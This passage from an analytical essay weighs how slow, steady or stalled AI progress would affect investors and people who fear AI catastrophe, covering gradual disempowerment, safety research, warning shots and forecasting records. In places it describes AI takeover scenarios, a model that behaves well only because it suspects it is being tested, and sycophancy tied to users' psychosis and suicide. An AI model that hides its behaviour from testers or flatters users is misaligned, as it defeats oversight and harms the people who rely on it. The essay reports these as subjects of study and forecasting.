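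Slow adoption is much less reassuring to catastrophists, since a system inside a laboratory can be dangerous before it has any customers. It might have fewer robots and automated factories to take over, which could delay a catastrophe, but laboratory staff would still have very little time to discover its goals.

If AI levels off below human ability, a takeover becomes unlikely for as long as the plateau lasts. This case should reassure catastrophists most, although many of them would expect somebody to get past the plateau eventually.

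Other dangers do not depend on a fast takeoff. Williams notes that AI systems found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software in 2026. A criminal needs only one to break into a hospital's records. A plateau would give defenders time to repair their software, but it would also let cheap models with no safeguards catch up with the best ones.

Power could become concentrated even without superintelligence. A government could gain power by using AI to read everyone's messages cheaply, even if that AI were no cleverer than its officials. And if self-improvement is slow because compute is scarce, whoever owns the most data centres will have an advantage that clever newcomers can't easily overcome. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport rejects the forecast of superintelligence but still expects the attempt to build it to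 cause damage.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) makes the most thorough argument for a slow catastrophe. Governments and companies have had to listen to people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, leaders can safely ignore more people, who then find it harder to demand protection. A state that gets most of its income from taxing AI companies, for example, has less reason to fear a general strike. People could lose influence this way without any AI rebelling or any single advance transforming the world.

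*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces one such path, in which firms adopt capable AI, people lose their jobs, and eventually they can't afford what they need to survive. In its account of gradual loss of control, small disruptions from many AI systems weaken society until some critical event sets off a catastrophe. Because no single system causes the catastrophe, most of the protection has to come later, from controlling how AI enters society and making sure people's needs are met.

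Unlike the takeover story, the argument for gradual disempowerment has the weakness that it depends on adoption. If firms take decades to reorganise, people keep their bargaining power for decades, which they can use to vote for taxes and benefits that protect them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) adds that these gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. If AI levelled off while people still did a third of all jobs better, employers and governments would go on needing them. Gradual disempowerment is therefore most plausible under a steady speed-up, and less plausible if adoption is slow or AI levels off.

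| | For investors | For catastrophists |
|---|---|---|
| Steady speed-up | Sales may cover the bills, but shares priced for an explosion lose value | More time to correct errors and smaller leads; gradual disempowerment remains a danger |
| Slow adoption | Bills may come due years before the revenue arrives | The danger inside the laboratory hardly changes; gradual disempowerment comes later |
| Levelling off | Research costs fall, but rivals catch up and prices drop | A takeover is unlikely while the plateau lasts; misuse and surveillance remain |

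### Safety work in a slow takeoff

People who want to prevent a disaster should do different work if takeoff is slow. Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so before the most powerful AI is built, somebody will build a slightly weaker version that already transforms the world. Safety researchers can then test their methods on systems that resemble the dangerous ones, and use those systems as assistants.

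Shlegeris (2022) argues in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect* that in a slow takeoff, alignment problems show up in ordinary systems, so companies work on many of them as part of their business. In a fast takeoff, the people who worry about extinction have to do more of the research themselves. If takeoff is slow, they can do more good by looking for faults that companies have little reason to fix. Companies will work on a chatbot that insults customers, but they might not work on a model that behaves well only because it suspects it is being tested, since its users have nothing to complain about.

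In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky objected that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect AI's large effects to be further in the future. If they are right, the warnings could come years before superintelligence and still be a long time from now.

Even clear warnings may not help if people get used to them. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, a forum essay, describes two ways society could come to treat AI as normal. AI might become like nuclear power, which everyone knows needs strict safety measures, perhaps after an accident on the scale of Chernobyl. Or people might see AI get steadily more capable without a catastrophe and dismiss the worriers as alarmist. The essay considers the second more plausible and grants that this reaction isn't entirely unreasonable. But years without a catastrophe don't show how capable AI can become before it causes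 one.

Another forum essay, *Preparing for a warning shot*, accepts that the assumption of no warning before a catastrophe now looks weaker, but says almost nobody is planning how to respond if a warning comes. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, is more pessimistic. It argues that laboratories respond to bad behaviour by retraining a model until the behaviour is rare, without finding out what caused it. Its example is sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, which was still a problem in August 2025, months after widely reported cases that ended in psychosis and suicide.

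The break-in at Hugging Face is better evidence than either essay, and it shows that people can be alarmed and still do very little. It worried the heads of both OpenAI and Anthropic, yet the training delay that Anthropic later announced amounted to only two or three days by the AI Futures Project's estimate.

### What failed forecasts would cost

Some forecasts are worded so that they can hardly fail. Hassabis has said that humanity is "standing in the foothills of the singularity", which is too vague to check in 2030, and Musk and Altman say humanity is already in the singularity.

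Amodei has made riskier predictions. He told Patel that he was at least 95% sure the country of geniuses would arrive within ten years, and that he found it hard to see how AI revenue would not reach trillions of dollars before 2030. If AI companies together earn $600 billion in 2029, his revenue prediction will have been wrong.

The cost to boosters would be mostly financial. A laboratory that keeps needing new capital would have to sell its shares for less or pay more to borrow. It would also find it harder to hire people who hope to make history. As Garfinkle points out, Anthropic's prospectus promises an "age of miracles" and also warns of existential risks. If neither came about, investors might stop believing both the promise and the warning.

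Catastrophists would lose attention. A senator who voted for a ban in 2027 and saw nothing alarming by 2032 would be hard to persuade again, even about misuse, which doesn't require an intelligence explosion. Campaigners who rest every demand on a fast takeoff therefore risk losing support for causes they could justify without one. *AI 2027* reduces the damage by publishing its revisions, though a critic can describe them as moving the goalposts.

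So far, the people who expected rapid progress have the better record on capabilities. Williams reports that superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July 2025. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario for the years up to 2026 has also held up surprisingly well. But these successes don't test whether progress will explode or how quickly the economy will change.

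Few people in either camp have stated clearly what would change their minds. Todd came close in the spring, when he listed what to watch over the following three months: how long a task Mythos could do with 80% reliability, whether the next models were above the trend, whether Anthropic's revenue stayed on its faster path, whether compute prices kept rising, and better estimates of how much AI helps researchers. By November the signs were mixed. METR had found a real acceleration, and Anthropic was still paying high prices for short-term compute, but its quarterly revenue growth had dropped from 144% to 47%. Todd could use his list to judge whether a takeoff was starting, but he didn't say what would persuade him that one was never coming.

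The argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is harder to test, because ten years of slow self-improvement wouldn't count against it. Its defenders could still say what evidence about AI's goals would reassure them, such as a method that reliably predicted how a model would behave once it no longer thought it was being tested. Sceptics should also say what evidence would change their minds, since several have announced that AI was about to stall and kept the same view when it didn't.

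### Right about the direction

Williams proposes splitting each of the predictions about self-improvement, superintelligence and social transformation into a claim about where AI is heading and a claim about how fast and how far it will go. He thinks the best sceptical arguments count only against the second claim. One such argument is that extraordinary events are rare, so a prediction of the largest and fastest change in history needs extraordinary evidence. This gives good reason to doubt a predicted date but little reason to think that AI research won't become more automated.

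He concludes that sceptics have to allow that the believers might be right, and that governments should take that possibility seriously. He also concludes that even if the sceptics are right about speed, the believers will have been right about something enormously important.

Some evidence supports his view of the direction. The length of software tasks that the best models can complete with a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months from 2019, and has doubled every three to four months since 2024. In the week Williams wrote, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

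Being right about the direction of progress can be too easy. Someone who predicted in 1900 that people would one day live on Mars may turn out to be right, but the prediction was no reason to invest in Martian settlement at the time. Without a rough date, a prediction is little help with decisions that can't wait. If AI progress levelled off for thirty years, the sceptics would have been right about more than speed for most people's practical purposes.

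Distinguishing the direction of AI progress from its timing helps with some decisions more than others. A government deciding whether to train inspectors or protect people who lose their jobs can act on the direction alone, because this work will be useful whether the change comes in 2030 or 2045. A company that has to pay for a data centre next year also needs to know the timing.

### Who can afford to be early

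Slow progress would hurt an investor who uses borrowed money much sooner than it would reassure a catastrophist. Suppose a fund has $100 million, borrows another $100 million and buys AI shares with the full $200 million. If the shares fall by half, the fund has lost everything. The lender will probably have sold the shares before then, so a tenfold rise five years later won't help the fund. Investors who paid with their own money can wait, as long as the company survives. Anthropic's commitments work rather like a loan, because many of the payments fall due whether or not customers come.

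Suppose a catastrophist puts the chance of extinction at 10% and expects the danger around 2030. Slower progress may move the danger to 2045, and the chance may fall to 5% if researchers use the extra years well. Both changes are very good news, but neither gives her a reason to stop worrying, especially if she has small children. She may have lost some credibility, and some money or a career, by acting on the wrong date, but no lender can force her to give up her view.

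If self-improvement is slow, investors' mistakes are easier to see than catastrophists'. A fund that is wrong about the date may go out of business, while a catastrophist can keep moving the date back, and some probably will. If progress is fast, the investor may become very rich, while the catastrophist gains nothing from having been right.

A wave of bankruptcies among AI companies would therefore be much stronger evidence that investors had overpaid for shares than that AI was safe. WorldCom's bankruptcy in 2002, for example, did not show that the internet was a fad. Slow progress could even add to the danger for a while, since a laboratory short of money might cut its safety staff first. If it went bankrupt anyway, its models would still exist, and its creditors would want to sell them.
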